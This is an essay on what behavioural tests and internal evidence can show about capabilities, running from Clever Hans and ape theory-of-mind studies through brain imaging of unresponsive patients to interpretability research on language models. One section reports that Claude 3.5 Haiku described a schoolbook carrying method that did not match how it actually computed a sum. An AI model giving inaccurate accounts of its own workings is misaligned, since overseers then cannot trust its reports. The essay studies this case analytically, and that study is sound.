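In *Clever Hans*, the psychologist Oskar Pfungst describes testing the horse both when the questioner knew the answer and when nobody present knew it. To test addition, von Osten whispered one number in the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so only Hans could have known the sum.

| Task | Correct when the questioner knew | Correct when nobody knew |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a number on a card | 98% of 42 | 8% of 49 |
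| Finding a written word | 14 of 14 | 0 of 12 |
| Adding two numbers | 29 of 31 | 3 of 31 |

In some of the exceptions, Hans may have picked up the answer from someone present. When he had to give the weekday of various dates, he got 4 of 14 right, but his keeper was there and happened to know the days for those four.

Hans evidently needed to see the questioner to answer correctly. Pfungst fitted the horse with large blinders and stood where Hans could hear but not see him. Hans got only 2 of 35 questions right when he certainly couldn't see the questioner, and 50 of 56 when he could. He wore the blinders in both cases, so discomfort can't explain the failures.

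An earlier attempt with smaller blinders had nearly given the opposite result. Hans kept straining to see round them. In 39 of 108 trials nobody could tell whether he had succeeded, and he answered 72% of those correctly. Von Osten counted them as trials in which Hans saw nothing, which would put the horse's score without sight at about 53%.

Pfungst found the cue by watching von Osten. After asking a question, von Osten leaned forward very slightly, and Hans began to tap. At the right number von Osten's head jerked up a little, and Hans stopped. Other successful questioners made the same movements without knowing it. Pfungst then made them on purpose. He told Hans to tap 13 but stayed bent forward until 20, and Hans tapped 20. He asked for the sum of 3 and 4 but didn't move until 14, and Hans tapped 14.

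Pfungst used a better behavioural test to find a difference between Hans and a horse that could add, which earlier observers had missed. He did not need to examine Hans's brain.

If Hans could add as reliably as his score of 29 out of 31 suggested, the chance of his getting only three right would be practically zero. A habit of relying on an easier method would explain why a horse that could add used the cue when he had it, but not why he did no better than guessing when he didn't. The tests don't show that Hans could never have learned to add with different training. Reacting to his teacher's head had always been enough to earn the reward, so he had no reason to learn anything harder.

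### Do apes know what others see?

Pfungst could remove the cue that Hans relied on. Researchers who study whether apes understand other minds have a harder problem, because any test has to show the ape something about what the other individual sees or knows.

Apes will choose food that a dominant animal can't see over food that it can, according to the 2017 study *Great apes distinguish true from false beliefs in an interactive helping task*. This suggests that they know what the other animal sees. The psychologist Daniel Povinelli doubted this. In experiments he published with Timothy Eddy in 1996, young chimpanzees could beg for food from either of two people, only one of whom could see them. They preferred a person who faced them to one who had turned away, but begged about as readily from someone with a bucket over her head as from someone who could see.

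Povinelli later argued, with Jennifer Vonk, that even consistent success wouldn't show that apes attribute sight to others. An ape might reason in either of two ways:

- visible cue → "she can see the food" → "she will go for it"
- visible cue → "she will go for it"

*Dogs do not use their own experience with novel barriers*, a 2024 study, gives an example of a rule that goes straight from a visible cue to the behaviour. An animal could follow the rule that someone will approach an item if her eyes are open and her body faces it. Every experiment needs a visible cue, so a critic can always propose a rule of this kind.

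Andrew Whiten has argued that crediting an animal with an idea of seeing can be the more economical explanation of its behaviour. Suppose that five cues show whether somebody can see, such as closed eyes or a wall in the way, and that seeing affects six kinds of action. An animal that links every cue directly to every action needs 5 × 6 = 30 rules. One that links the cues to a single idea of seeing, and that idea to the actions, needs only 5 + 6 = 11. This doesn't prove that apes have the idea, since they might have learned all 30 rules. One way to test for it is to teach an animal a new cue. If the animal has the idea, it should be able to apply the cue to all six actions at once.

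### The barrier experiments

Povinelli and Vonk proposed a test of this kind, developing an earlier suggestion by Cecilia Heyes. A chimpanzee tries on two head coverings that look equally opaque from outside, but only one lets the wearer see. It then chooses which of two people to beg from, each wearing one of the coverings. It has never watched anyone act while wearing either covering, so it can't have learned a rule from other people's behaviour, and its only evidence of who can see is its own experience of wearing them.

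In 2015, Katja Karg and colleagues let chimpanzees examine two barriers, one opaque and the other see-through only at close range. During the test, both looked opaque to the chimpanzees. They took into account which barrier a person could see through when competing with that person for food, but not when the task was to follow the person's gaze. The failure on the gaze task counts against the idea that the chimpanzees had a single concept of seeing that they could apply in every situation, though they may also have cared less about gaze than about food.

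A later experiment combined barriers with a test of false belief. *Empirical challenges from the comparative and developmental literature* describes the best-known version of this test for children, in which a doll called Sally puts a marble in her basket and goes for a walk. While she is away, a doll called Anne moves the marble to a box. Children pass if they say that Sally will look in the basket. Apes can't answer in words, so researchers use tests in which the apes either help someone or watch. Bugnyar (2017), in *Apes perform like infants in false-belief tasks*, discusses a study by Christopher Krupenye, Fumihiro Kano and colleagues that tracked where apes looked. Before a person reached for an object, the apes tended to look where that person would expect to find it.

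In 2019, Kano and colleagues gave some apes close experience of a see-through barrier, and others close experience of an opaque one that looked the same from a distance. All the apes then watched films in which someone moved an object and then took it away while a man was behind such a barrier. As the man came back for the object, the apes who knew the barrier as opaque tended to look at the place where he had last seen the object, while those who knew it as see-through did not. If the apes had been following a rule about what was visible in the film, both groups would have looked in the same places.

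Critics can still explain the result with a rule that doesn't involve any idea of seeing. An ape that had been behind the opaque barrier had discovered that it couldn't respond to events on the other side, and it could have concluded that anyone behind that barrier won't respond to them either. Defenders can answer that an ape that extends a discovery about itself to others, and uses it to predict something new, is doing most of what people mean by attributing sight. The two sides then disagree partly about what an idea of seeing is, and more barrier experiments won't settle that.

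The other part of the dispute is empirical. Dogs in the 2024 study didn't use their own experience of barriers to work out what others could see, so not every clever animal passes the test. Several laboratories have failed to repeat some of the infant looking-time and eye-tracking results on which the ape tests depend, so the ape results need to be repeated too.

Povinelli's objection to a particular experiment is strong if he can name a rule the ape could have followed and explain how the ape could have learned it. The objection is much weaker if he claims only that some such rule must exist, because no results could count against that claim.

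### Pictures or sentences in the mind

Psychologists studying people faced a similar difficulty in the 1970s, although their subjects could talk. Most people seem to see the rooms of their home when they try to count its windows from memory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Imagery* distinguishes this experience from the picture-like representations that might explain it. Nobody in the debate denied the experience, but they disagreed about whether the mind stores visual information in something like a picture or in something like sentences, such as "the lamp is left of the door".

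Stephen Kosslyn thought that response times supported the view that mental images are like pictures. *Theories of Mental Representation*, a textbook chapter, describes his 1978 experiments. People memorised a map of an imaginary island, then pictured it and moved their attention from one place to another. They took longer when the places were further apart on the map, as they would if they were scanning a picture.

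Anderson (1978), in *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery*, argued that such results could not decide the question. A representation predicts nothing until a theory also says which processes work on it, and a theorist can choose the processes to suit. Take a picture theory with three steps. *E* encodes what the person sees, *T* transforms the resulting picture, and *D* turns the final picture into a response. Now let *f* be a translation from pictures into sentences that loses no distinctions, so that *f*⁻¹ recovers the original picture. A sentence theory can use these steps instead:

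*E*\* = *f* ∘ *E*,  *T*\* = *f* ∘ *T* ∘ *f*⁻¹,  *D*\* = *D* ∘ *f*⁻¹

The symbol ∘ means that the step on its right happens first. When the three new steps follow one another, each *f*⁻¹ cancels the *f* before it:

*D*\* ∘ *T*\* ∘ *E*\* = *D* ∘ *f*⁻¹ ∘ *f* ∘ *T* ∘ *f*⁻¹ ∘ *f* ∘ *E* = *D* ∘ *T* ∘ *E*

The two theories therefore give the same response to everything, like the carrying machine and the counting machine.

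Anderson illustrated the argument with an experiment by Lynn Cooper and Roger Shepard, who showed people tilted letters and asked whether each was normal or a mirror image. On the picture theory, the mind holds the letter as a grid of filled and empty squares and rotates it in small steps until it is upright. On the sentence theory, the mind holds a list of the letter's lines and a number for its tilt, and reduces that number in small steps. If each step covers 10 degrees and takes 50 milliseconds, both theories predict 0.3 seconds for a tilt of 60 degrees and 0.6 seconds for 120. He thought changing a number slowly was no more arbitrary than rotating a picture slowly.

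### Replies to Anderson

The proof holds only if the translation preserves every distinction that the original theory uses. A sentence theory that recorded only "there is a letter R", for example, couldn't imitate the picture theory. To match response times, the imitation must also translate and calculate quickly enough. Anderson accepted that knowledge of the brain might rule this out. He also allowed that simplicity and efficiency could favour one theory, and he made an explicit exception for "decisive physiological data".

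Hayes-Roth (1978), in *Distinguishing theories of representation*, replied that the theorem didn't support Anderson's conclusions and that differences in representation can lead to qualitatively different performance. That is clearly true of theories whose processes stay fixed. A sentence theory that lets the mind reset the tilt to zero in a single step predicts that people take no longer over a letter tilted by 120 degrees than one tilted by 60, and the experiment refutes it. Anderson can save the sentence theory only by changing the process. Response times are therefore good evidence against particular combinations of representation and process, even if they can't refute a representation on its own.

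Zenon Pylyshyn agreed that a theory has to specify both, but he didn't accept that the choice between them was hopeless. He replied in 1979 that a good theory should explain why the results come out as they do, as well as match the behaviour. A theorist who adds slow steps just to fit Cooper and Shepard's results has explained less than one whose account requires those steps. If the same fixed set of basic operations also predicts results in other tasks, the theorist has less room to adjust it after each experiment.

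Pylyshyn favoured sentence-like representations, and he had a simpler explanation of Kosslyn's results. People know that it takes longer to look across a larger distance. When an experimenter asks them to imagine scanning a map, they may draw on this knowledge and take the appropriate time. To test this, he gave people tasks that involved imagining a map but not travelling across it, and found that their response times no longer grew with distance. His behavioural experiment distinguished between explanations that had fit Kosslyn's results equally well.

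### What brain imaging added

By the 1990s, researchers could look for the physiological data that Anderson had mentioned. Parts of the visual cortex at the back of the brain form a map of the visual field, in which neighbouring points in a scene activate neighbouring patches of cortex. In 1995, Kosslyn and colleagues scanned people's brains while they pictured objects with their eyes closed. Small imagined objects activated the part of the map that handles the centre of vision, while large ones activated parts that handle areas further from the centre.

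The size of an imagined object changed where activity occurred in the brain, which was a good reason to think that imagery uses some of the same brain mechanisms as sight. The theory that mental images are stored as sentence-like descriptions hadn't predicted this result, although it could accommodate it. Pylyshyn replied that activity laid out like a picture doesn't show that the brain uses the layout when a person answers questions about the image. Some people with severe damage to the primary visual cortex still report vivid imagery, which suggests that imagery doesn't always require this area.

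Researchers therefore learned more from the scans about where imagery happens than about how later processes use the information. To settle the original question, they would have to show that the arrangement of the activity affects what the rest of the brain does with it.

### Inferring a mental process from brain activity

Most studies that use brain scans rely on inferring a mental process from activity in the brain region that is supposed to serve it. Poldrack's 2006 article *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?* calls this "reverse inference". One of its examples is a study of mother rats in which suckling their pups activated the striatum, a region associated with reward, more than cocaine did. The researchers concluded that suckling was more rewarding than cocaine, but this doesn't follow logically, because other processes might activate the same region.

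Poldrack argued that such evidence can still raise the probability of a process, and he measured by how much in one case. Broca's area, on the left side of the brain, is famous for its role in language. He searched a database of imaging experiments for activity in a 20-millimetre cube there:

| | Language task | Other task |
|---|---|---|
| Active | 166 | 199 |
| Not active | 703 | 2,154 |

The area was active in 166 of 869 language comparisons, or 19.1%, and in 199 of 2,353 others, or 8.5%. If the probability that a task involves language is 0.5 beforehand, Bayes' rule gives

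P(language | active) = (0.191 × 0.5) / (0.191 × 0.5 + 0.085 × 0.5) ≈ 0.69

Activity in this language area therefore raises the odds that language is involved by a factor of only about 2.3. Inactivity is even weaker evidence. The same table gives a probability of about 0.47 that language is involved when a scan shows no activity there, because most of the language experiments showed none either.

The strength of the evidence depends on how selective the region is. When the region was a 4-millimetre cube, the odds rose by a factor of 4.5, but with a 40-millimetre cube they rose by a factor of only 1.7. The estimates also depend on which experiments people had run and entered in the database, and on how those experiments were classified. The category "language" covers many processes, and a psychologist usually wants to know about one of them.

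Poldrack points out that inferences from behaviour have the same limitation, since several processes can produce the same response.

### Patients who cannot show that they understand

Inferring from a failed behavioural test that a patient lacks awareness can, for some patients, affect decisions about whether to continue treatment. People in a vegetative state open their eyes at times but show no sign of awareness. Doctors look for signs by giving commands, such as asking the patient to move a hand, but a patient who understands the command and can't move will fail the test.

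In 2006, Adrian Owen and colleagues reported in *Science* on a woman who met the criteria for a vegetative state. They asked her to imagine playing tennis or walking through her home while they scanned her brain with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood oxygen as a sign of brain activity. *The Potential Role of fNIRS in Evaluating Levels of Consciousness* reports that imagining tennis activated an area involved in planning movement, and imagining her home activated areas involved in finding one's way. The activity was indistinguishable from that of healthy volunteers. Owen and colleagues concluded that she was aware and had decided to cooperate.

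Greenberg (2007), in *Comment on "Detecting Awareness in the Vegetative State"*, suggested that the last words of each command might have triggered the brain activity without awareness. He proposed an ordinary sentence as a control, "Sharleen was playing tennis", and a command that mentioned both tasks, "Imagine visiting the rooms in your home after playing tennis." A patient who was only reacting to the last word would show brain activity associated with tennis.

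Nachev and Husain (2007), in *Comment on "Detecting Awareness in the Vegetative State"*, objected more generally that brain activity accompanying conscious imagining in healthy people shows conscious imagining in a patient only if the activity can't occur without it. They also doubted that the woman had made a decision, because if her brain hadn't responded, Owen and colleagues would have concluded that she was unaware, not that she had refused.

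As *Is the "Minimally Conscious State" Patient Minimally Self-Aware?* recounts, Owen and colleagues replied that the activity lasted for the full 30 seconds of each task, whereas an automatic reaction to a word should fade sooner. They also reported that ordinary sentences about tennis and houses produced no such sustained activity in a healthy volunteer. This test was the right kind of evidence because it measured how the brain responds to the words when nobody has asked the person to imagine anything. But a test of one healthy volunteer can't show how often an injured brain might produce such activity automatically.

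In a follow-up study, 4 of 23 vegetative patients responded to the commands. Researchers also developed tests using electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through the scalp and doesn't need a large scanner. Cruse, Chennu and colleagues (2012), in *Detecting Awareness in the Vegetative State*, used EEG to test a man whom doctors had repeatedly diagnosed as vegetative over 12 years. They asked him to try to move his left and right hands, and found electrical evidence that he was trying.

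### How many patients respond?

The largest study so far, *Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness* (Bodien, Allanson and colleagues, 2024), combined results for 353 patients from six centres. Of the 241 patients who gave no visible response to commands, 60 (25%) responded on fMRI, EEG or both.

The 241 patients included people in a coma or vegetative state and people whom doctors classed as minimally conscious because they showed some sign of awareness, such as following an object with their eyes. Based on the percentages in the study, the 60 who responded included about 28 of the roughly 140 patients in a coma or vegetative state (about 20%) and about 32% of the minimally conscious patients. The rate also varied from 2% to 45% between centres, which used different tasks and recruited different kinds of patients.

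Bodien and colleagues gave the same brain tests to 112 patients who could visibly follow commands or speak intelligibly. Only 43 (38%) passed. The other 69 had already shown an ability at the bedside that the scanner or electrodes failed to detect. The tests require sustained attention for several minutes, and the researchers had set strict criteria to avoid false passes. Even when the centres had tried their methods on healthy volunteers, between 70% and 100% responded.

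Suppose that a patient has a 0.5 probability of being able to follow commands, that 38% of patients who can do so pass the brain test, and that 5% of those who can't pass it by some automatic reaction:

P(can follow | pass) = (0.38 × 0.5) / (0.38 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 0.5) ≈ 0.88

P(can follow | failure) = (0.62 × 0.5) / (0.62 × 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.5) ≈ 0.39

On these assumptions, a pass is strong evidence, but doctors learn little from a failure. The 5% rate of false passes is only an illustration. At 20%, a pass would raise the probability to just 0.66. Nobody can measure the rate directly in these patients, because there is no independent way to identify those who can't follow commands.

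fMRI and EEG also agreed with each other hardly more than chance would predict. Bodien and colleagues suggest that patients' awareness may vary from hour to hour, or that the two methods measure different things. Either possibility is a reason to repeat the tests before concluding that a patient can't respond.

### Is a brain response behaviour?

These brain-scan results could support either side of the argument about behavioural tests. They come from inside the patient's head, so they seem to show that internal evidence can reveal a capability that behaviour has missed. But the researchers also gave a command and checked for the right response, as a doctor does at the bedside. The scan can therefore also be seen as a behavioural test, in which the patient answers through the scanner as someone who can't speak might answer through a keyboard.

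The keyboard comparison works best when the patient can use the response as a code. In the 2010 follow-up study by Martin Monti and colleagues, one patient answered questions about his life by imagining tennis for one answer and his home for the other. His brain activity matched the correct answer to five of six questions. Correct answers would still have been evidence that he understood if the researchers had swapped the two meanings. The study also answers Nachev and Husain's complaint about choice, because the words of the question didn't determine which activity to imagine.

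Owen's original study depended more on the kind of brain activity it recorded. The woman had no code and no questions to answer, so the case for her awareness relied on the resemblance between her brain activity and that of people known to be imagining. That was partly evidence about mechanism. A sceptic could object that words might trigger the activity automatically. A sceptic who said the same of the man's answers, which came from the same scanner, would also have to explain how an automatic reaction could produce five correct answers.

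Either kind of result is more direct evidence about understanding than about experience. *Can she hear me?*, a 2026 paper on such patients, also discusses what they experience and whether they suffer. Following a command for half a minute is good evidence of language, memory and attention. Most people will also take it as evidence of consciousness, but that inference depends on a view about how consciousness relates to these abilities.

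### Why the link has to come first

A brain scan alone does not show what a person is imagining. Researchers knew that activity in a certain area went with imagining tennis because they had asked healthy volunteers to imagine it, and the volunteers' behaviour gave good reason to believe that they understood and complied. If people had been unable to report what they were doing, the volunteers' scans would have been as hard to interpret as the patient's.

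The link between a pattern of brain activity and a mental process can then fail to hold in a new case. An injured brain may have reorganised itself, so that the pattern seen in healthy people occurs without the process, or the process occurs with a different pattern. This risk is moderate for a patient whose brain was ordinary until an accident, and much greater for another species. In people, for example, an area near the junction of the temporal and parietal lobes is often active when they think about others' beliefs. If a scan found activity in the corresponding area of a chimpanzee's brain, Povinelli could ask how anyone knew that the area did the same job there. The obvious way to find out would be to see whether the activity occurred when chimpanzees attributed beliefs, but it is disputed whether they ever do.

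Once researchers have established a link, they can use it to correct the behavioural tests that helped establish it. The bedside examination missed all 60 patients who responded in Bodien and colleagues' study. Researchers rely on behaviour to interpret the scans, but this correction isn't circular, because the volunteers' behaviour was much clearer than the patients'.

If the only evidence linking brain activity to an ability is that the two occur together, Poldrack's doubt remains that some other process may have produced the activity. Pfungst removed a similar doubt by moving his own head and making Hans tap the wrong number. Doctors can rarely alter a patient's brain activity just to see what changes, but neural network researchers can alter a network's internal state whenever they like.

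## When looking inside a neural network settles the question

A neural network works in layers, and each layer passes a list of numbers to the next. These numbers are the network's internal activity. Researchers can record all of them, change any of them and let the calculation continue, but it is hard to work out how the numbers relate to a capability.

Sometimes looking inside a network only suggests a better test. *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (Budding, 2025) describes an image classifier that scored well at recognising horses. Researchers found that it relied on a watermark that appeared in every horse picture it was trained on. The test pictures came from the same collection, so its score did not reveal this. Anyone who knows about the watermark can test the classifier on horse pictures without one.

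Other claims about what goes on inside a network are harder to check, because someone first has to show what a piece of internal activity does.

### What a probe can find

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read one piece of information from a network's activity. Suppose they want to know whether a language model registers that a sentence is about the past. They run thousands of labelled sentences through the model, record the activity at one layer and train the probe to predict the labels. The simplest kind, a linear probe, gives each number *x*ᵢ in the activity a weight *w*ᵢ and adds a constant *b*:

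score = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *b*

A positive score means "past" and a negative score means "not past". If the probe does well on new sentences, the activity contains the information.

A model may not use the information that researchers can decode from its activations. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II*, compare this to throwing block letters that spell a word into a pond. With good enough equipment, someone could work out the word from the ripples, but nobody would conclude that the pond represented the word.

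A probe can also succeed by learning the task itself. Suppose a layer only stores two inputs, each 0 or 1, and a researcher wants to know if the network has computed whether exactly one of them is 1. A linear probe can't compute this from the stored inputs, for the same reason that a single artificial neuron can't, but a probe with an extra layer can learn to. That probe could therefore succeed even if the network never computed the answer.

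In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed using control tasks to check whether a probe's success comes from the network or from the probe's own learning. If the real task is to identify parts of speech, the control task gives every word in the vocabulary a random label, so that "dog" might be a 3 wherever it appears. The network can't have learned these labels, so a probe can get them right only by memorising them. Suppose a linear probe gets 97% of the parts of speech and 71% of the random labels right, while a more complex probe gets 97% and 93%. The complex probe's success is much weaker evidence that the network encodes parts of speech, because it does almost as well on labels the network never learned.

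### Changing the activity

To find out whether a network uses some information, researchers can change the activity that carries it and see whether behaviour changes as predicted. Beckmann and Queloz (2025) describe an example in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*. Researchers found a pattern of activity in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures, and that reached its highest levels only when the bridge came up. When they held the pattern at ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model said it was the Golden Gate Bridge.

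This shows that the pattern can affect what the model writes. It is weaker evidence about what the pattern does in ordinary use, since the pattern's activity normally never reaches that level. More precise interventions can test narrower predictions. In work that Budding discusses, researchers edited a model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in a different city. The model's directions to the tower then used landmarks from that city, although only the tower's location had been edited.

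Researchers can also copy a value from one calculation into another, which they call an interchange intervention. When the carrying machine adds 47 and 38, it carries 1 and prints 85. An engineer replaces this carry with the one from 42 + 31, which is 0, and lets the machine finish. If the altered part holds the carry, the machine will print 75. The counting machine has no part that works like this, so an intervention can distinguish the two machines.

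### Addition on a circle

The best-understood method inside a trained network is one for modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. Five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock, because the count starts again after 12. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues published an analysis of a small network that had learned to add this way with a modulus of 113, so that 55 + 71 gives 126 − 113 = 13.

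There are only 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible sums, and the researchers trained the network on some of them. It soon got all of those right but did badly on the rest, as a lookup table of the training sums would. After about 10,000 passes through the training examples, its accuracy on the other sums rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed improvement "grokking".

The training penalised large weights, which favoured a compact general method over memorising each answer. Nanda and colleagues switched off parts of the network at different stages of training and found that the general method had formed gradually, before accuracy on unseen sums jumped. The jump came only as the penalty removed the memorised answers. A behavioural test shortly before the jump would have suggested that the network had merely memorised its examples, even though it had already formed a general method.

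The method represents numbers as positions on a circle. Let *θ* = 2π*k*/113, where *k* is a whole number that sets how far apart neighbouring numbers are. The network represents *a* by the cosine and sine of *θa*, and does the same for *b*. It then finds the position of their sum:

cos *θ*(*a* + *b*) = cos *θa* cos *θb* − sin *θa* sin *θb*

sin *θ*(*a* + *b*) = sin *θa* cos *θb* + cos *θa* sin *θb*

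Because 113 steps lead back to the start, 126 steps end at the same place as 13. The network doesn't need a separate step to subtract 113. Finally, it gives each possible answer *c* a score:

cos *θ*(*a* + *b* − *c*) = cos *θ*(*a* + *b*) cos *θc* + sin *θ*(*a* + *b*) sin *θc*

The score is 1 for the right answer and lower for every other. On a single circle, though, some wrong answers come very close. With *k* = 1, for example, the answer 14 scores 0.998. A larger *k* separates 13 from 14 but brings other wrong answers close instead. The network therefore combined the scores from five circles. Two are enough to show why this helps:

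| Answer to 55 + 71 | Score with *k* = 1 | Score with *k* = 20 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 14 | 0.998 | 0.443 | 1.441 |
| 30 | 0.586 | 0.998 | 1.584 |

An examiner could have checked all 12,769 sums without looking inside the network. The analysis also shows that the network calculates its answers, which rules out a lookup table of the kind Ned Block imagined. Anyone who thinks that adding requires working out the sum needs this evidence as well as the correct answers.

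In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Ziqian Zhong and colleagues found other networks that reach the same answers by using the point halfway between *a* and *b*. For all pairs with the same sum, these halfway points lie on one line through the centre of the circle, so the line identifies the sum. If *a* and *b* are on nearly opposite sides, the halfway point is close to the centre, and the right answer's lead in score over the others on that circle shrinks. Adding the angles gives the same lead however far apart *a* and *b* are. Researchers can therefore tell which method a network uses from its scores, even when both methods give the same final answers.

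Both methods work for numbers the network hasn't seen together, so neither is a reason to deny that a network can do modular addition.

These were tiny networks trained on a single task. Several studies from 2024 and 2025 found related methods in full-sized language models doing ordinary addition. The models compute a sum modulo several numbers at once, such as modulo 2, which shows whether it is even, and modulo 10, which gives its last digit.

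### How a Claude model added 36 and 59

In 2025, Anthropic researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models, adds two-digit numbers. To add 36 and 59, the model ran several calculations in parallel. One estimated the total at about 92. Others found the sum's last digit, 5, and its last two digits, 95. The model combined these results and answered 95.

When asked how it had got the answer, the model said it had used the schoolbook method, adding 6 and 9 to get 15, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens. The analysis found no such sequence of steps. The model had learned from text in which people explain addition this way, so it could give that explanation regardless of how it had computed the answer.

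The model's explanation was itself behaviour, and the internal evidence shows that it was wrong. But that evidence covers only how the model produced one kind of short answer, so it doesn't show that the model lacks the schoolbook method. If the model wrote out a long sum column by column, it might well carry digits as it described.

It also doesn't show that the model can't add. Beckmann and Queloz point out that the modular routes resemble the way people carry digits, since both deal with tens and hundreds separately. Someone who thinks addition requires a single procedure for numbers of any length could reasonably want more evidence, because routes that work for two-digit numbers may not extend to twenty-digit numbers.

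### A board inside a network

The Othello network is closer to the dispute over Bender and Koller's octopus, which is about whether a system that sees only text can keep track of what the text is about. Othello is a two-player game on a board of 64 squares. A player must place a disc so that it traps a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. One move can change many squares, so nobody can read the position directly from a list of moves.

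In 2023, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a language model on such lists without giving it the rules or showing it a board. It learned to produce legal moves almost every time. They also trained it without any game that opened with a particular move, about a quarter of all possible games. It still produced legal moves in those games, so it wasn't relying on memorisation.

They then trained probes to read the state of each square from the network's activity. Linear probes that classified discs as black or white did badly. More complex probes had error rates as low as 1.7%, but a complex probe can compute part of the answer itself. Nanda and colleagues later tried linear probes that classified discs as "mine" or "yours", from the point of view of the player about to move. These read the board almost perfectly.

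Both teams also changed the activity that recorded a disc, and the network then chose moves that were legal on the altered board but not on the real one. Li compares this to a crow that overhears people calling out their moves and begins to call out legal ones. Someone finds seeds on its perch laid out like the board and rearranges them, and the crow's next call fits the new arrangement. It would be hard to deny that the crow was using the seeds to keep track of the game.

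The interventions are good evidence that the network uses a representation of the board, but how it uses and updates it is less clear. In 2024, Lin and colleagues found many local rules, including one that updated certain squares only when a player moved to A4 and particular neighbouring squares were occupied. Some neurons tracked how far the game had gone and made moves that were common at that stage more likely. Nanda and colleagues had already noticed that the network seemed to rely less on its board representation in the last few moves, perhaps because simpler rules were enough by then.

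The network understands the position for most of the game if understanding means keeping track of the discs. The local rules are evidence against the idea that it applies one general rule about trapped discs. Together, those local rules might cover every square, so the network could play legally without a general rule.

### Degrees of understanding

Beckmann and Queloz use findings like these to argue that mechanisms can justify saying that a language model understands something. They take understanding to consist in grasping connections, and distinguish three levels of it. At the level of concepts, a model connects different descriptions of the same thing, as with the Golden Gate Bridge. At the next level, it connects concepts into facts about the world and can track changes, as the Othello network does. At the highest level, it uses a compact method that covers many separate cases, such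 as the one for modular addition.

They don't give a whole model a single rank, because it may use a "motley mix" of good and bad mechanisms. For example, researchers found that language models had a mechanism for logical inference, but that other mechanisms, sensitive to plausibility, could override it. The models were less willing to accept a valid argument if its premises were absurd. A model can therefore have a working method for logic and still give the wrong answer. If the test is meant to show whether the model has that method, the result is a false failure.

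In 2025, Jack Merullo and colleagues partly separated a language model's memory from its more general abilities by removing weights that mattered for only a few inputs. The model became much worse at reciting text and answering factual questions from memory, but it largely kept its ability to reason logically and answer questions about a supplied text. This counts against the view that such a model does everything by recalling its training data.

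Konigsberg objected that machines lack the background that supports our judgements about other people. Grzankowski (2024), in *Real Sparks of Artificial Intelligence and the Importance of Inner Interpretability*, starts from a similar objection and concludes that evidence about a language model's mechanism has to provide some of the missing support. Grzankowski doesn't require the mechanism to be human.

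Beckmann and Queloz's argument for graded understanding is a good reply to critics who say that language models contain only statistics about which words occur together. It is weaker against someone who rejects its starting point and thinks that no amount of internal structure adds up to meaning. John Searle, for example, could accept that a network contains the trigonometric method and still deny that it understands what numbers are.

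They also go too far in writing that even broad success can't reveal whether a model relies on unifying mechanisms or on many shallow ones. Tests designed to distinguish between the two can reveal the difference, as the detours did for the taxi-route models.

### Several explanations for one network

All these findings depend on researchers having identified the right mechanism. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested whether the usual standards identify only one mechanism. They trained a very small network to output 1 when exactly one of its two inputs was 1. There are several ways to compute this. One is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1, and another is to check whether the first is 1 without the second, or the second without the first.

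The network was small enough for the researchers to list all its circuits, meaning the parts that connect input to output. They found 85 circuits that answered everything correctly with the rest of the network removed. These circuits had an average of about 536 consistent interpretations each as a series of logical steps, or roughly 45,500 in all. The researchers also started with two methods and looked for places where the network might carry them out. Both methods fitted perfectly under interventions, in 159 different ways.

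Widening each of the two hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of circuit interpretations from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, though not to one. In a bigger network trained to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, the researchers found 3,209 working circuits in the last few layers alone.

Méloux and colleagues discuss several replies. Someone who wants to predict or control a network may not mind having two explanations if both work. Researchers could also require more of an explanation, such as an account of the parts of the network it leaves out. The problem might also be less severe in large models than in the toy networks they studied, but Méloux and colleagues think anyone who believes this should show why.

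When several explanations fit a network, researchers have to choose between them to say which logical steps it takes, but they can say that it has a general method without choosing, provided that every explanation that fits includes one. If some explanations involve a general method and others a store of answers, it remains open whether the network has a general method. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) takes a similar approach, offering a procedure for estimating whether two networks share an explanation without first finding out what it is.

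### When almost any algorithm fits

The logical steps in a proposed explanation rarely match single neurons, so researchers look for a mathematical map that translates the network's activity into the explanation's terms. To change the carry in an addition network, for example, they translate the activity, replace the value that stands for the carry and translate the result back into activity. They then count how often the output changes as the explanation predicts.

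Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if there is no limit on how complicated the map from a network's activity to an algorithm's variables can be, it can make any network fit any algorithm. The proof rests on assumptions they consider reasonable, including that different inputs always produce different activity. A sufficiently complicated map can then recognise each input from the activity and supply whatever value the algorithm needs. Like an overpowered probe, the map itself performs the computation that researchers were looking for in the network.

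They also showed this in practice, using the task of completing sentences such as "Anna and Tom had lunch, and Tom gave the bill to", where the answer is Anna. Their maps scored perfectly under interventions in language models with random weights, which had learned nothing. They found good matches in small trained models that couldn't do the task, too.

This resembles John Anderson's argument about mental images, which also relied on a translation. Anderson thought physiological evidence might still decide between the rival theories. Sutter and colleagues' result shows that even access to every number inside a system isn't enough to settle the question, unless something limits how researchers may translate those numbers.

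Researchers usually allow only linear maps, which can rotate and stretch the activity but can't perform arbitrary calculations on it. The proof doesn't apply to linear maps. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) supports the restriction on the grounds that information a linear map can read is probably also easy for later parts of the network to use. But small networks sometimes store information in ways a linear map can't read, so researchers may miss it.

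*Parasite Features* (2026) shows that linear maps can also mislead, by connecting causally unrelated features that together imitate the variable researchers were looking for. In one experiment, a more flexible map made the gender of a sentence's subject control whether the verb was singular or plural. A successful intervention can therefore support a false explanation. The paper adds that finding such an imitation doesn't mean the real variable is absent, because the network might store it in a form that a linear map can't read.

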